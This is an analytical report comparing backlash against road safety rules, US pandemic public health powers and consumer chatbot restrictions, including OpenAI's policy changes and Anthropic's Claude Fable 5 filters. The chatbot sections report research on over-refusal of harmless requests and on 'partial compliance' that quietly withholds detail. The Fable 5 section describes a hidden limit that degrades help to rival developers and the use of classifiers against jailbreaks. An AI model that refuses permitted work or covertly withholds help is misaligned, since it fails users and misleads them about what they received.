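The Welsh limit burdened nearly everyone who drove in a town, while Ontario's cameras burdened only speeding drivers and the owners of their cars. Wales had more reason to repeal its measure if only the number of people affected mattered, but the type of burden also differed. A driver held to 20 mph loses a little time on each trip, usually along with everyone else on the road, whereas a ticket demands money from one person, who may not have been driving. Welsh drivers were fined too, and road.cc reported 5,711 offences under the limit in south and mid Wales in June 2024 alone, more than in the previous seven months combined. Those fines enforced a rule that people could oppose or defend on its merits, while Ontario relied on the fines themselves as the safeguard.

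Cost also affected the two measures differently. Introducing the Welsh limit had cost more than £30 million, so opponents could not easily present it as a scheme to raise revenue and called it a waste instead. That argument weakened once the government had spent the money, because putting the old signs back would add to the cost. Ontario's government could remove the cameras at little expense to itself. Municipalities lost the income, and the law limited what they would owe camera companies for ending contracts early.

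Local exceptions helped the Welsh limit because people with a reasonable complaint about one road could ask for an exception instead of repeal. They did not address the objections of people who opposed the limit on principle, such as Farage, who described it as government telling people that "you must comply with us". Local choice also protects a safeguard only if the higher level of government does not override it. Each Ontario municipality had decided whether to install speed cameras, but that did not save the cameras.

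The most important difference was probably who was politically responsible for the measure. Ontario's cameras appeared under Ford's government, in office since 2018, but municipalities ran them and collected the fines. The province could therefore end them and side with angry drivers without admitting a mistake of its own. Welsh Labour had made the 20 mph limit a flagship policy. Repealing it would have meant telling voters that the petitioners were right, so ministers admitted to errors in the details and kept the rest.

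Elections had a less direct effect. Ford had won re-election in February 2025, seven months before he announced the ban, so he was not responding to an imminent vote. In Wales, opponents had to wait more than two and a half years for a chance to change the government. By then the limit was familiar, the casualty figures had improved, and the party best placed to replace Labour supported it. If the election had been held in the summer of 2024, when 72% of voters opposed the limit, the parties might have found it harder to defend.

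### Other road safety rules

Neither backlash has weakened other road safety rules much so far. Ontario kept its red light cameras, although they also photograph cars and lead to fines. But the ban abolished owners' liability for speeding, so municipalities cannot try a better-designed speed camera unless the province changes the law again. It also ended the income that cities such as Barrie had been spending on traffic calming, and the new provincial fund may or may not replace all of that money.

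Nation.Cymru reported that 20 mph schemes have become increasingly common across the UK, so the dispute over the Welsh limit could still spread. Reform-led councils in England have promised to remove low-traffic neighborhoods, which restrict through traffic on residential streets, even in some areas that never had any. These promises look more like an attempt to win over drivers in general than a reaction to the Welsh limit.

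## Pandemic rules and the loss of public health powers

Since 2020, more than half of American states have changed the powers of their health officials, and many have weakened them. Many of the new laws apply to every disease, not only COVID-19, so they are a much stronger candidate for spillover than Ontario's speed camera ban or the dispute over the Welsh speed limit, which did little damage to other road safety rules. It is less clear that irritation with the pandemic rules caused the American laws.

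Pandemic rules were far more burdensome than seat belt laws or 20 mph limits. Governors and health officials closed businesses and schools, restricted gatherings and required masks. In 2021 many governments and employers also required people to be vaccinated to go to work or enter public places.

### What the states took away

The number of states that curbed health officials' powers depends on which laws are counted. KFF Health News' *Underfunded and Under Threat* reported at least 26 by September 2021. The Center for Public Health Law Research (2022) at Temple University found 21 by mid-2022, but it counted only new limits on emergency orders. A Washington Post analysis quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Restrictions on state public health authorities* (2023) found at least 30 by March 2023, nearly all with Republican legislatures.

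The Temple center also counted individual bills, in *Trends in US State Public Health Emergency Laws, 2021–2022* (2023). Between January 2021 and May 2022, state legislators introduced 1,531 bills on public health authority and enacted 191. Of the new laws, 65 reduced emergency authority and 17 expanded it. Most regulated how officials could use their powers, and 30 stopped local governments from using particular measures, such as mask mandates. Some laws did several of these things.

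At least 15 states limited emergency powers, and legislators in some of them can now overturn a governor's orders, according to Truthout's *Over Half of States Have Rolled Back Public Health Powers During Pandemic*, a reprint of the KFF Health News investigation. By September 2021, at least 16 states had limited health officials' power to order masks, quarantine or isolation, and at least 17 had banned COVID-19 vaccine mandates or passports or made them easier to avoid. Health officials in Ohio can no longer force people who have been exposed to a disease into quarantine, and state officials in North Dakota cannot tell people to wear masks.

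A ban on COVID-19 vaccine mandates removes only the safeguard that people were angry about. Limits on quarantine also weaken the response to other diseases, because health departments used quarantine against them long before 2020 and will need it again.

New restrictions later became rarer. *Recent State Legislative Attempts to Restructure Public Health Authority* lists 42 relevant laws from May 2022 to October 2023, some of which supported public health measures. According to the Association of Immunization Managers' *2025/2026 State Legislative Sessions* (2026), legislators introduced only seven bills mainly about health officials' authority in the year to July 2026 and enacted one. That law requires local health commissioners in Nebraska to get written approval from a majority of the elected county board or city council before taking certain measures, including distributing vaccines.

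The earlier laws still matter, though. *Weakened public health powers raise outbreak risks*, a June 2026 NPR report from Michigan Public, counted at least 15 laws in 11 states that had made it harder to declare a public health emergency. Officials often need that declaration before they can hire emergency staff or waive routine rules. Health departments have also lost staff and money, and some officials who faced threats during the pandemic are now reluctant to use the powers they still have.

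### The campaign against school vaccine mandates

Every state requires children to have certain vaccines before they start school, and these requirements are decades older than COVID-19. If anger at the pandemic rules ended these requirements, it could do far more harm than any limit on mask orders. So far, most attempts to end them have failed.

Florida has come closest to dropping some of its vaccine requirements. In September 2025 Governor Ron DeSantis and the state's surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, promised to end every such mandate in Florida law. Ladapo said each of them "drips with disdain and slavery". A more modest bill in the next legislative session would have let parents refuse school vaccines for reasons of conscience, as 17 states already do. According to the Florida Senate's analysis, it would also have prevented the surgeon general from ordering anyone to be vaccinated in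 a declared emergency, whatever the disease.

The bill died in the Florida House. When DeSantis's allies tried again in a special session in April 2026, the Republican speaker, Daniel Perez, refused to bring the issue to the floor. KFF Health News' *Efforts To End School Vaccine Mandates Hit a Wall in Florida* reported that he worried about children going to school without vaccines "that have been working for decades". Legislators also had an election coming, and in a 2025 poll, 81% of American parents supported school vaccine requirements.

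Florida's health department can stop requiring four of the vaccines needed for school entry without the legislature's approval. In August 2026 it proposed ending the requirements for vaccines against hepatitis B, chickenpox, pneumococcal disease and Hib, a bacterium that can cause meningitis, as Sheridan (2026) reported in *Florida seeks to repeal four vaccines from school entry requirements*. By October it had removed a new exemption for moral and ethical beliefs from the proposal and scheduled a public hearing, according to Sexton (2026) in *Exemption for moral, ethical beliefs zapped from DeSantis administration's proposed vax rule*. The requirements for measles and polio vaccines are in state law, so only the legislature can end them.

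In other states the campaign has produced many bills but few laws. The Association of Immunization Managers, which represents government vaccination programs, counted 84 bills to loosen vaccine requirements or widen exemptions in the year to July 2026. Only two passed, both minor and both in New Hampshire. One lets more kinds of medical staff sign exemption forms, and the other limits vaccine requirements for adults living in foster homes. None of the 17 bills to ban vaccine mandates in general became law. Arizona's legislature passed a broad ban on vaccine and mask requirements, but the governor vetoed it. Idaho had enacted a broad "medical freedom" law in April 2025, before this count began.

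Some states moved in the opposite direction, passing fourteen new laws that reduced their dependence on federal vaccine advisers, whose recommendations had changed under the Trump administration. Several of the laws give state health officials more authority to recommend vaccines or decide which ones insurers must cover. All fourteen passed in places where Democrats control the legislature.

### Experiments and surveys on compulsion

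Even if no legislature reacts to a vaccine mandate, it could damage trust and make people less willing to accept other vaccines. Betsch and Böhm (2016), in *Detrimental effects of introducing partial compulsory vaccination*, tested this with an online game in which 297 people made vaccination decisions. The first vaccine was compulsory for 144 players and voluntary for the other 153, and the second was voluntary for everyone. Among players with rather negative views of vaccination, compulsion caused anger and reduced uptake of the second vaccine by 39%. The players' choices affected their rewards, but nobody received an injection, and the effect appeared in only part of a small sample.

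For *Vaccination policy reactance*, Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues (2021) ran surveys and experiments with 4,629 people in Germany and the United States. They found that reactance to a COVID-19 vaccine mandate made people less willing to get a flu shot and to follow other pandemic precautions.

Albarracin, Jung and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Rather than inducing psychological reactance, requiring vaccination strengthens intentions to vaccinate* (2021), based on four studies of Americans in early 2021. In a survey of 299 people, 86% said they would get the COVID-19 vaccine if they needed it for work, travel or school, while 68% said they would want it that day if it were free. This comparison is weak because someone who said no to the second question might only have wanted to wait.

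The three experiments avoided that problem by asking people to imagine an employer who either required a vaccine against a new disease or left the choice to them. In the largest, with 606 people, those who imagined a requirement rated their likelihood of getting vaccinated at 3.59 on a five-point scale, and those who imagined a choice rated it at 3.36. The requirement had almost the same effect on people who were especially prone to reactance. The other two experiments, with 359 and 357 people, found slightly smaller gains.

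Both sets of findings can be true. Albarracin and colleagues asked about the vaccine that the employer required, and people who refused it might lose their jobs. Betsch and Böhm measured whether people took a different vaccine once they were free to choose. A mandate can therefore increase uptake of one vaccine while putting some people off others. The largest of the American experiments provides slight evidence of this. When the employer required vaccination, people prone to reactance felt less moral obligation to get vaccinated, although they still said they were more likely to do so.

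The best evidence on how attitudes to compulsion change over time comes from Germany, where Schmelz and Bowles surveyed the same 2,653 people in the spring and autumn of 2020 (*Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism*, 2021). The share who fully agreed to be vaccinated if the government enforced it fell from 44% to 28%, even though daily infections had risen fifteenfold. Support for voluntary vaccination hardly changed, at about two-thirds, so people had turned against enforcement rather than the vaccine.

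Some of that opposition was temporary. In *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process* (2022), Schmelz and Bowles surveyed the same 2,018 people three times, the last time in May 2021. Opposition to enforced vaccination rose from 29% to 43% during 2020, then fell to 32% by May 2021. In all three surveys, 3.3% of people opposed voluntary vaccination and 16.5% opposed enforced vaccination. Three-quarters of those who opposed enforcement every time were willing to get vaccinated voluntarily in at least one survey.

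Schmelz and Bowles concluded that an early mandate could have hardened opposition that would otherwise have faded. They estimated that a mandate in late July 2021, when about 73% of German adults had received at least one dose, would have had little net effect on the attitudes of the rest. About half of the undecided would have changed their minds, but nearly as many would have come to favor vaccination as to oppose it. They warned that a mandate might still have made vaccinated people less willing to get later doses. Germany had no general mandate during these surveys, so people were reacting to a hypothetical rule. Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm found that resistance to a rule is usually highest before it starts.

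### What happened when governments required proof

In the summer of 2021, France, Italy and Germany began requiring COVID certificates for places such as restaurants and bars, though Germany did so only where infections were high. People qualified if they had been vaccinated, had recovered from COVID or had tested negative. In *The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake*, Oliu-Barton, Pradelski and colleagues (2022) used a model of how innovations spread to estimate how many people would have been vaccinated without the certificates. They compared their results with earlier estimates by Mills and Rüttenauer and by Karaivanov and colleagues, who had used other methods and studied shorter periods.

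| Estimated increase in first doses, as percentage points of the population | France | Italy | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliu-Barton and colleagues, to the end of 2021 | 13.0 | 9.7 | 6.2 |
| Mills and Rüttenauer, to 40 days after the rules began | 12.8 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| Karaivanov and colleagues, to the end of October 2021 | 8.0 | 12.1 | 4.7 |

Mills and Rüttenauer's estimate for Germany is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero. Oliu-Barton and colleagues estimated that the extra vaccinations prevented about 4,000 deaths in France, 1,300 in Italy and 1,100 in Germany by the end of the year, although the German figure is also uncertain. They could not prove that the certificates caused the increase in vaccination, but three methods gave broadly similar results for France and Italy. Vaccination would have slowed if reactance had been the main response.

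Other measures had less consistent effects. In the review *The barriers, facilitators and association of vaccine certificates on COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, 12 of 16 studies linked certificates to greater uptake or willingness to be vaccinated. *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Incentives in Europe* also links certificates to more vaccinations, but reports mixed results for full mandates. Daily doses kept falling after Austria's mandate and rose only temporarily after Italy's. *State COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates and Uptake Among Health Care Workers* associates American state mandates with an increase in vaccination of 3 to 6 percentage points among health workers in the first four weeks. Between 84% and 88% of these workers were already vaccinated before the mandates.

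These studies cover the required vaccine. To see whether mandates reduced uptake of other vaccines, Rains and Richards (2024) compared American states that had mandated COVID-19 vaccination with states that had banned such mandates. They reported that people in the mandate states got fewer boosters and flu shots. Fitzgerald (2024), in *US states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination see higher, not lower, take-up*, found that this apparent evidence of spillover depended on one questionable choice.

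Rains and Richards had compared only states with similar COVID-19 vaccination rates. If a mandate raised a state's rate from 60% to 70%, their method would compare that state with one that reached 70% without a mandate, where people were presumably keener on vaccines to begin with and so got more flu shots too. When Fitzgerald removed this adjustment, people in the mandate states got more boosters and flu shots, not fewer. He does not claim that mandates caused this, because the two groups of states differed in many other ways.

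### Exemptions before and after the pandemic

In the 2025–26 school year, 4.2% of American kindergartners, or about 155,000 children, had an exemption from at least one required vaccine, according to CBS News' *School vaccination rates inch down again to record low*. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported a rate of 2.5% for 2019–20, the last school year that began before the pandemic, so the rate has risen by about two-thirds in six years. The vast majority of exemptions are for nonmedical reasons.

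The timing only partly fits a backlash against pandemic rules. More than a third of the increase came in the last year, when the rate rose from 3.6% to 4.2%, long after most COVID-19 mandates had ended. Experts attribute the recent rise to turmoil caused by federal health officials. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a leader of the antivaccine movement, became health secretary in 2025 and has repeatedly tried to reduce the vaccines recommended for children. Anger at pandemic rules may have been one of many things that helped him reach that position. Exemptions also rose in 41 states and the District of Columbia, so the increase was not confined to the states that had curbed public health powers.

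Exemptions explain only part of the gap in protection. Vohnoutka (2026) reported in *Kindergarten Vaccine Exemptions Hit Record High, New CDC Data Shows* that more than 280,000 kindergartners lack full protection against measles. Even if every exempt child were among them, at least 125,000 of these children would have no exemption. Some of their parents may have missed appointments or not handed in the paperwork. Over three-quarters of states were below the 95% target for measles vaccination in 2025–26, according to KFF's *Kindergarten Routine Vaccination Rates Continue to Decline* (2026), and measles cases have reached a 35-year high.

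### Irritation or party

States with stricter pandemic rules were generally less likely to curb public health powers, which suggests that irritation was not the main cause of the curbs. Democratic-led states tended to keep their restrictions longer, but nearly all the states that limited health powers had Republican legislatures. Florida never had a statewide mask mandate, although some of its counties did, and its leaders have gone further than almost any others in attacking vaccine mandates.

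Organization also helped the opponents of emergency powers. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group with corporate backing, promoted a model bill to restrict those powers, and KFF Health News found that it appeared to have inspired dozens of state bills. In Patashnik's terms, the opponents had the means and the opportunity to act. Health officials, who were best placed to defend the powers, lacked both because they had little money for lobbying and were busy running the largest vaccination campaign in American history.

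But party leaders and lobbyists did not invent the discontent. In May 2021, Pennsylvania voters, who had chosen Joe Biden six months earlier, approved a constitutional amendment that ends a governor's emergency declaration after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. People had also suffered much more than irritation, since closures cost them income and disrupted their children's schooling for months. Officials also damaged their own credibility, for example by discouraging the public from wearing masks early in 2020 and then recommending them within weeks. A legislature that limits emergency powers for these reasons is responding to real harm and real mistakes, even if it goes too far.

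Distrust and false beliefs about vaccines also contributed to the backlash, and their effects are hard to separate from those of the rules themselves. Among the Germans Schmelz and Bowles followed, beliefs and attitudes predicted consistent opposition to a mandate far better than characteristics such as sex or education. Opponents tended to distrust public institutions and to doubt that the vaccines worked. A less irritating mandate would not have changed either attitude, though a mandate can deepen distrust in people who already feel it.

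The pandemic rules probably made some backlash likely almost everywhere, and party control and organized lobbying largely determined where it led to laws limiting public health powers. Milder rules might have reduced public anger, but Florida's example suggests that many of those laws would have passed anyway.

### Correction or overcorrection

Supporters of the curbs object that unelected officials and governors restricted people's lives for months without a vote. James Hodge, a public health law professor at Arizona State University, told NPR he was "fine with" the changes adding accountability to "some of the most restrictive public health measures in the United States". Others want the government out of medical decisions altogether. One campaigner told WUSF (2026), a Florida public radio station, that people should be able to take "no vaccines or take as many vaccines as they like".

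The case against COVID-19 vaccine mandates grew stronger as the pandemic went on. *Coercion and Its Discontents* sets out the usual defense of a vaccine mandate, which is that the government may stop people from harming one another and must protect the vulnerable. That defense weakened when the vaccines proved less effective at stopping infection with new variants, because an unvaccinated worker then posed less additional risk to vaccinated colleagues. It remains strong for measles, because the vaccine prevents most infections and children too young to get it depend on other people's immunity. Someone can consistently think that the COVID-19 mandates went too far and that schools should keep requiring measles shots.

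Critics of the curbs reply that legislators were too angry or hurried to distinguish good uses of power from bad ones. The Network for Public Health Law's *State Laws Limiting Public Health Protections* (2022) argues that states passed the laws in haste and that many will hamper everyday public health work as well as the response to the next pandemic. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of public health law at Georgetown University, told NPR that the country is now "in a much weaker position" to handle an emergency. Elizabeth Platt of the Temple center expects officials to lose time working out which powers they still have.

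The critics are right about only some of the laws. Letting a legislature end an emergency order after three or four weeks still allows officials to act quickly at the start, when speed matters most. Nebraska's requirement for advance approval could delay those first steps, and a ban on quarantining exposed people rules out a basic tool however dangerous the disease is. Gostin and Georges Benjamin, who heads the American Public Health Association, warn mainly about future emergencies and do not point to an outbreak that the new laws have already made worse. The loss of power is well documented, but how many people die because of it will depend on which disease spreads next and in which states.

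## Refusals in consumer chatbots and whether users leave

Opponents of mask mandates campaigned against them, but people who dislike a chatbot's refusals can switch to another chatbot within minutes. The company that sets the rules therefore has to worry about losing customers as well as about protests. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI faced loud protests over ChatGPT's restrictions, but its number of users kept growing. It also faced lawsuits from families who say ChatGPT had too few restrictions.

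### Why chatbots refuse harmless requests

Companies train chatbots partly by scoring their answers. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and engineers use those judgments to build a reward model, a program that scores new answers. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. If harmful answers score far lower than needless refusals, this training encourages the chatbot to refuse any request that looks slightly suspicious.

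Suppose a chatbot's training scores a useful answer at 1, a refusal at 0 and a harmful answer at −100 (these numbers are invented). Answering then scores better on average than refusing only if the chance of harm is below about 1%, so the chatbot would learn to refuse a type of request even if 98 of every 100 people who made it meant no harm. Researchers call this over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

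Some chatbots also have a separate classifier that checks each request before the model answers. Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, blame much over-refusal on classifiers that look only at the request. These classifiers block alarming questions that the model might have answered with a warning or a harmless explanation. Li and Zhan's classifier instead uses the model's internal activity to predict whether the answer will be harmful. In their tests on models that handle images and text, it matched the safety of existing filters and blocked far fewer harmless requests.

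A single word can trigger a refusal. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a message in which the writer said they were proud to be Jewish and loved their people. Meta's Llama-3-8B replied that it could not provide a response that might seem discriminatory. A later version, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 16% of harmless messages that mentioned Jewish people.

### How common over-refusal is

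Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 models that anyone can download and collected more than 7.1 million answers. Two of those models, one Llama and one Qwen, also sorted the answers into refusals, safe answers and harmful answers. One of the four tests consisted mostly of harmless requests that look dangerous, and over-refusal rates on it ranged from 0.26% to 40.7%.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered harmfully |
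|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, how often a model refused harmless requests was almost unrelated to how often it mishandled harmful ones (the correlation was −0.03). Airavata, an Indian model, made both errors often, while Qwen made neither often. The refusal figures are more reliable, because the two AI judges mostly agreed about refusals but often disagreed about which answers were harmful.

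Newer models did not always refuse less. On another test, over-refusal rose from 6.6% in Llama-2-7B to 8.6% in Llama-3.1-8B, but it stayed low in every generation of Qwen. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a developer's training choices matter more than a model's size or design.

These rates overstate how often people run into refusals in ordinary use, because researchers chose many of the requests to provoke mistakes. Llama-3-8B refused only 2.8% of a set of harmless prompts drawn from Wikipedia. Most of the models are also small and older than the consumer chatbots of late 2026.

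For those chatbots, the evidence is more anecdotal, but it shows that over-refusal persists. In *I used to love Claude*, Grush (2026) describes asking Anthropic's chatbot for help with a story in which aliens deliver lost writings that cast doubt on some religions. Claude refused, even after he explained that it was fiction. When he entered the same prompts in a new conversation, Claude wrote the story, and he found this inconsistency worse than the refusal.

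### What people dislike about a refusal

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment with 480 Americans that the wording of a refusal matters a great deal to users. Each participant received a series of questions to ask a chatbot and a motive for each one. For example, a participant might ask how to recover deleted messages from a phone, either to help a relative save family photos or to expose another person's private conversations.

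Each participant rated eight responses that the researchers had prepared. Some responses answered the question completely, and others refused in one of four ways. A direct refusal only declined, and an explained refusal added a reason. A redirection declined but offered related information. Partial compliance gave general information without usable detail and did not mention that anything was missing.

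The table shows the average ratings on a seven-point scale, calculated from the study's regression results.

| Type of answer | Satisfaction | Frustration | Willingness to use the chatbot again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Redirection | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Explained refusal | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Direct refusal | 2.1 | 5.2 | 2.5 |

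The participants' motives hardly affected their ratings. The type of answer explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate they judged an answer to be, while the motive explained 0.04%. This may partly be because they were acting, and someone who is only pretending to spy on a stranger has little reason to feel guilty or frustrated.

Partial compliance seems to have done best because people barely noticed the refusal. They rated it only 1.3 points less compliant than a full answer, compared with 4.2 points less for a direct refusal. Zheng and colleagues compare it to the polite ways people avoid a request without saying no.

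Partial compliance can mislead users because it doesn't tell them that something was withheld. Participants even rated it slightly more transparent than an explained refusal, which does tell them. In real use, a person who needs the missing detail will probably ask again, and may feel deceived on discovering that the vagueness was deliberate. A chatbot could give the same general information and say what it left out, but the answer might then lose much of its appeal. Redirection is close to that approach, and people liked it little better than an explained refusal.

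Chatbots seldom use partial compliance. Zheng and colleagues found it less often than other kinds of refusal across nine models, and the reward models they tested often scored it lowest. More recent models still tend to refuse bluntly. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6. Most refusals were explicit, and most models justified them by calling the request wrong rather than citing the company's rules. Moral criticism may suit a request for help with a crime, but it could shame someone who asks about self-harm.

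### How ChatGPT became stricter and then looser

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, took his own life in April 2025. His family alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). By March 2026 OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to users' deaths.

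OpenAI began tightening its restrictions in September 2025. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2025) announced parental controls and a plan to send some conversations to a slower, more careful model if the user seemed to be in acute distress, whichever model the user had chosen. Two weeks later, *Building towards age prediction* (OpenAI, 2025) said the company would put teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these conflicted.

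The Decoder reported that by the end of the month the system was switching models for any "sensitive or emotional topics". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the switch applied to one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

*OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* (Nield) reports that many paying users were furious that they could not turn off the switching between models or easily tell when it happened. One complained of "silent overrides" and argued that adults should be able to choose a model that suits their own tolerance for risk. ChatGPT was still answering these users, so their complaint was less about refusals than about losing control over a product they had paid for.

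The stricter system did improve ChatGPT's answers. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that unsatisfactory responses about suicide and self-harm had fallen by 65%. That estimate measures the quality of answers, not the number of deaths prevented. About 0.15% of users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. With more than 800 million weekly users, that was over a million people, as Çelebi noted in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025). OpenAI also acknowledged that it had to tolerate some false positives to catch enough of the real cases.

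Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already promised in October 2025 to relax other restrictions through an "adult mode" that would allow erotic conversations from December. In January OpenAI (2026) also promised to deal with unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses".

OpenAI kept the second promise in March with a new default model, described in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026). To show the difference, the company asked the old and new models for help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot. The old model began by explaining at length what it could not do, because accurate calculations might make a weapon more effective. The new one asked for the weight of the arrow and the distance to the target.

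This loosening may have made the model less safe. In OpenAI's tests, the new model did worse than its predecessor on self-harm and forbidden sexual content, according to the company's safety report. OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses about self-harm when it tried the model on real users, and could not yet explain the discrepancy. Al Hasan and Biswas showed that different models can combine few needless refusals with few harmful answers, but that does not mean a company can relax an existing model without making it less safe.

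OpenAI delayed adult mode twice and then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. According to The Next Web, advisers feared that users would form unhealthy emotional attachments, some employees thought the project did not fit the company's mission, and some investors saw a large risk to the company's reputation for a small gain. Engineers could not reliably keep illegal scenarios out of the explicit material. The system that estimated users' ages was also wrong about roughly one person in ten, so it could have let teenagers in and kept adults out.

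ChatGPT became stricter still for teenagers. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version that automatically enrolls anyone it detects as under 18 and rules out romantic language and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Common Sense Media, a child safety group, tested it and still called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, 2026). In September, adult mode had no release date and ChatGPT was still restricting erotic requests (Crítica, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, 2026). The protests therefore won adults a less preachy chatbot but did not undo the protections OpenAI introduced after the deaths.

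### Complaints and departures

Angry users do not necessarily leave, and the loudest complaints can come from very few people. Users protested when OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, an older model known for its warmth (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users were still choosing it each day. This figure somewhat understates the model's following, because OpenAI had brought it back at the request of paying subscribers, who are a minority of users. The protest was also partly about the newer model's cold personality, which is a different complaint from over-refusal.

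Data Phoenix mentions reports that users canceled their subscriptions over the tone of GPT-5.2, which told people to take a breath and assured them that they were not broken. Data Phoenix doesn't say how many canceled, and these users were reacting to condescension more than to blocked requests.

Opinion about Claude was divided too. In a poll of 168 readers that accompanied Grush's article, 36% said Claude had become far too preachy and pushed back too hard, while 39% had had no problems. Readers who click on an article about Claude getting worse are more likely than most users to be dissatisfied, so the share of all users with that complaint is probably lower than 36%. Grush had considered moving to Google's Gemini, mainly because it was better value, but had stayed because Claude was better at following long conversations.

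Polls like this and app store ratings measure complaints, not how many users leave. Someone can give an app one star and keep using it every day. A chatbot with fewer restrictions also has to be good enough at everything else to be worth switching to. People who want erotic conversations can already have them with smaller companies' chatbots, but OpenAI's investors did not think that market was big enough to justify the risk.

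ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gave a total of 1.2 billion for the company in September 2026, although the two counts may not cover exactly the same products. Growth on that scale rules out a mass departure of users, but a smaller loss could go unnoticed, since a million people are only 0.125% of 800 million. Losing a million paying subscribers would also hurt OpenAI far more than losing a million free users.

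In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, a single direct refusal cut people's stated willingness to use the chatbot again from 5.5 to 2.5. If real users behaved that way, a chatbot that often refused them would soon lose many of them. The growth suggests this isn't happening, probably because most people rarely meet a refusal and those who do are annoyed only briefly, then come back because the chatbot is useful for other things. The users most likely to leave are those whose work or hobbies keep setting off the filters, and they are too few to affect the totals much.

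### The cost of too little protection

The losses from weak safeguards are easier to document than the losses from irritating ones. OpenAI listed lawsuits over users' deaths among the top risks to its business in a March 2026 document for investors.

Character.AI, an AI companion service once worth more than $1 billion, fared much worse. After lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, it announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In December it announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, about 3% of its earlier value, subject to court approval. The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The lawsuits may not have been the only cause of the bankruptcy, because startups also fail when they overspend or lose to larger competitors.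 But no chatbot company is known to have collapsed because it refused too many requests.

The lawsuits also explain why OpenAI's restrictions had stronger defenders than most road safety rules, whose beneficiaries rarely know what protected them. When a chatbot is too permissive, the victims can be identified and their families can sue. For a consumer chatbot, pressure from such lawsuits can outweigh the irritation of many more people who only have to rephrase a question.

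## The restrictions on Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time, with two kinds of restriction. Visible filters sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A hidden limit made Fable 5 less useful to people building rival AI systems. Users grumbled about the filters, which stayed strict for weeks or months, but the hidden limit caused such an outcry that Anthropic stopped hiding it within about a day. On June 12 the US government forced the company to withdraw the model because officials thought its safeguards were too weak.

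### How the visible filters worked

In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model of this class, only to a small group of organizations that defend important software, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Fable 5 made that level of ability available to everyone. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is available only to vetted partners.

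Fable 5's new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on a stronger model's answers. When a classifier flagged a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic argued that this fallback was far better for users than a refusal. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report, developers who had built Fable 5 into their own software had to turn the fallback on. Otherwise, the system blocked the flagged request and returned a reason.

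The biology filter was the broadest. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but Fable 5 at first diverted almost every question about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explained that the same work can serve medicine and weapons. People who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to stop, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

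Anthropic's own tests gave it some reason to worry. In one exercise, six PhD biologists each worked with an AI expert and Mythos 5 to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist did better than all three teams that had one. The sample was tiny and the task was beneficial, but if the model can make up for missing expertise in defending crops, it might do the same for someone attacking them. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, but was much less sure of this than it had been with earlier models.

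Anthropic also set its classifiers to flag many requests that it knew were probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says it was much larger than in any earlier release. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so the classifiers miss fewer dangerous ones. The margin also helps against jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to trick the safeguards. A minor jailbreak may get an attacker just past the classifier's boundary, where requests are still mostly harmless.

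Many of Fable 5's false positives were therefore deliberate. Anthropic could have avoided some of them by delaying the release until it had a more precise filter. It estimated that this would take weeks or months, and chose to release the model sooner even though the false positives would annoy some users.

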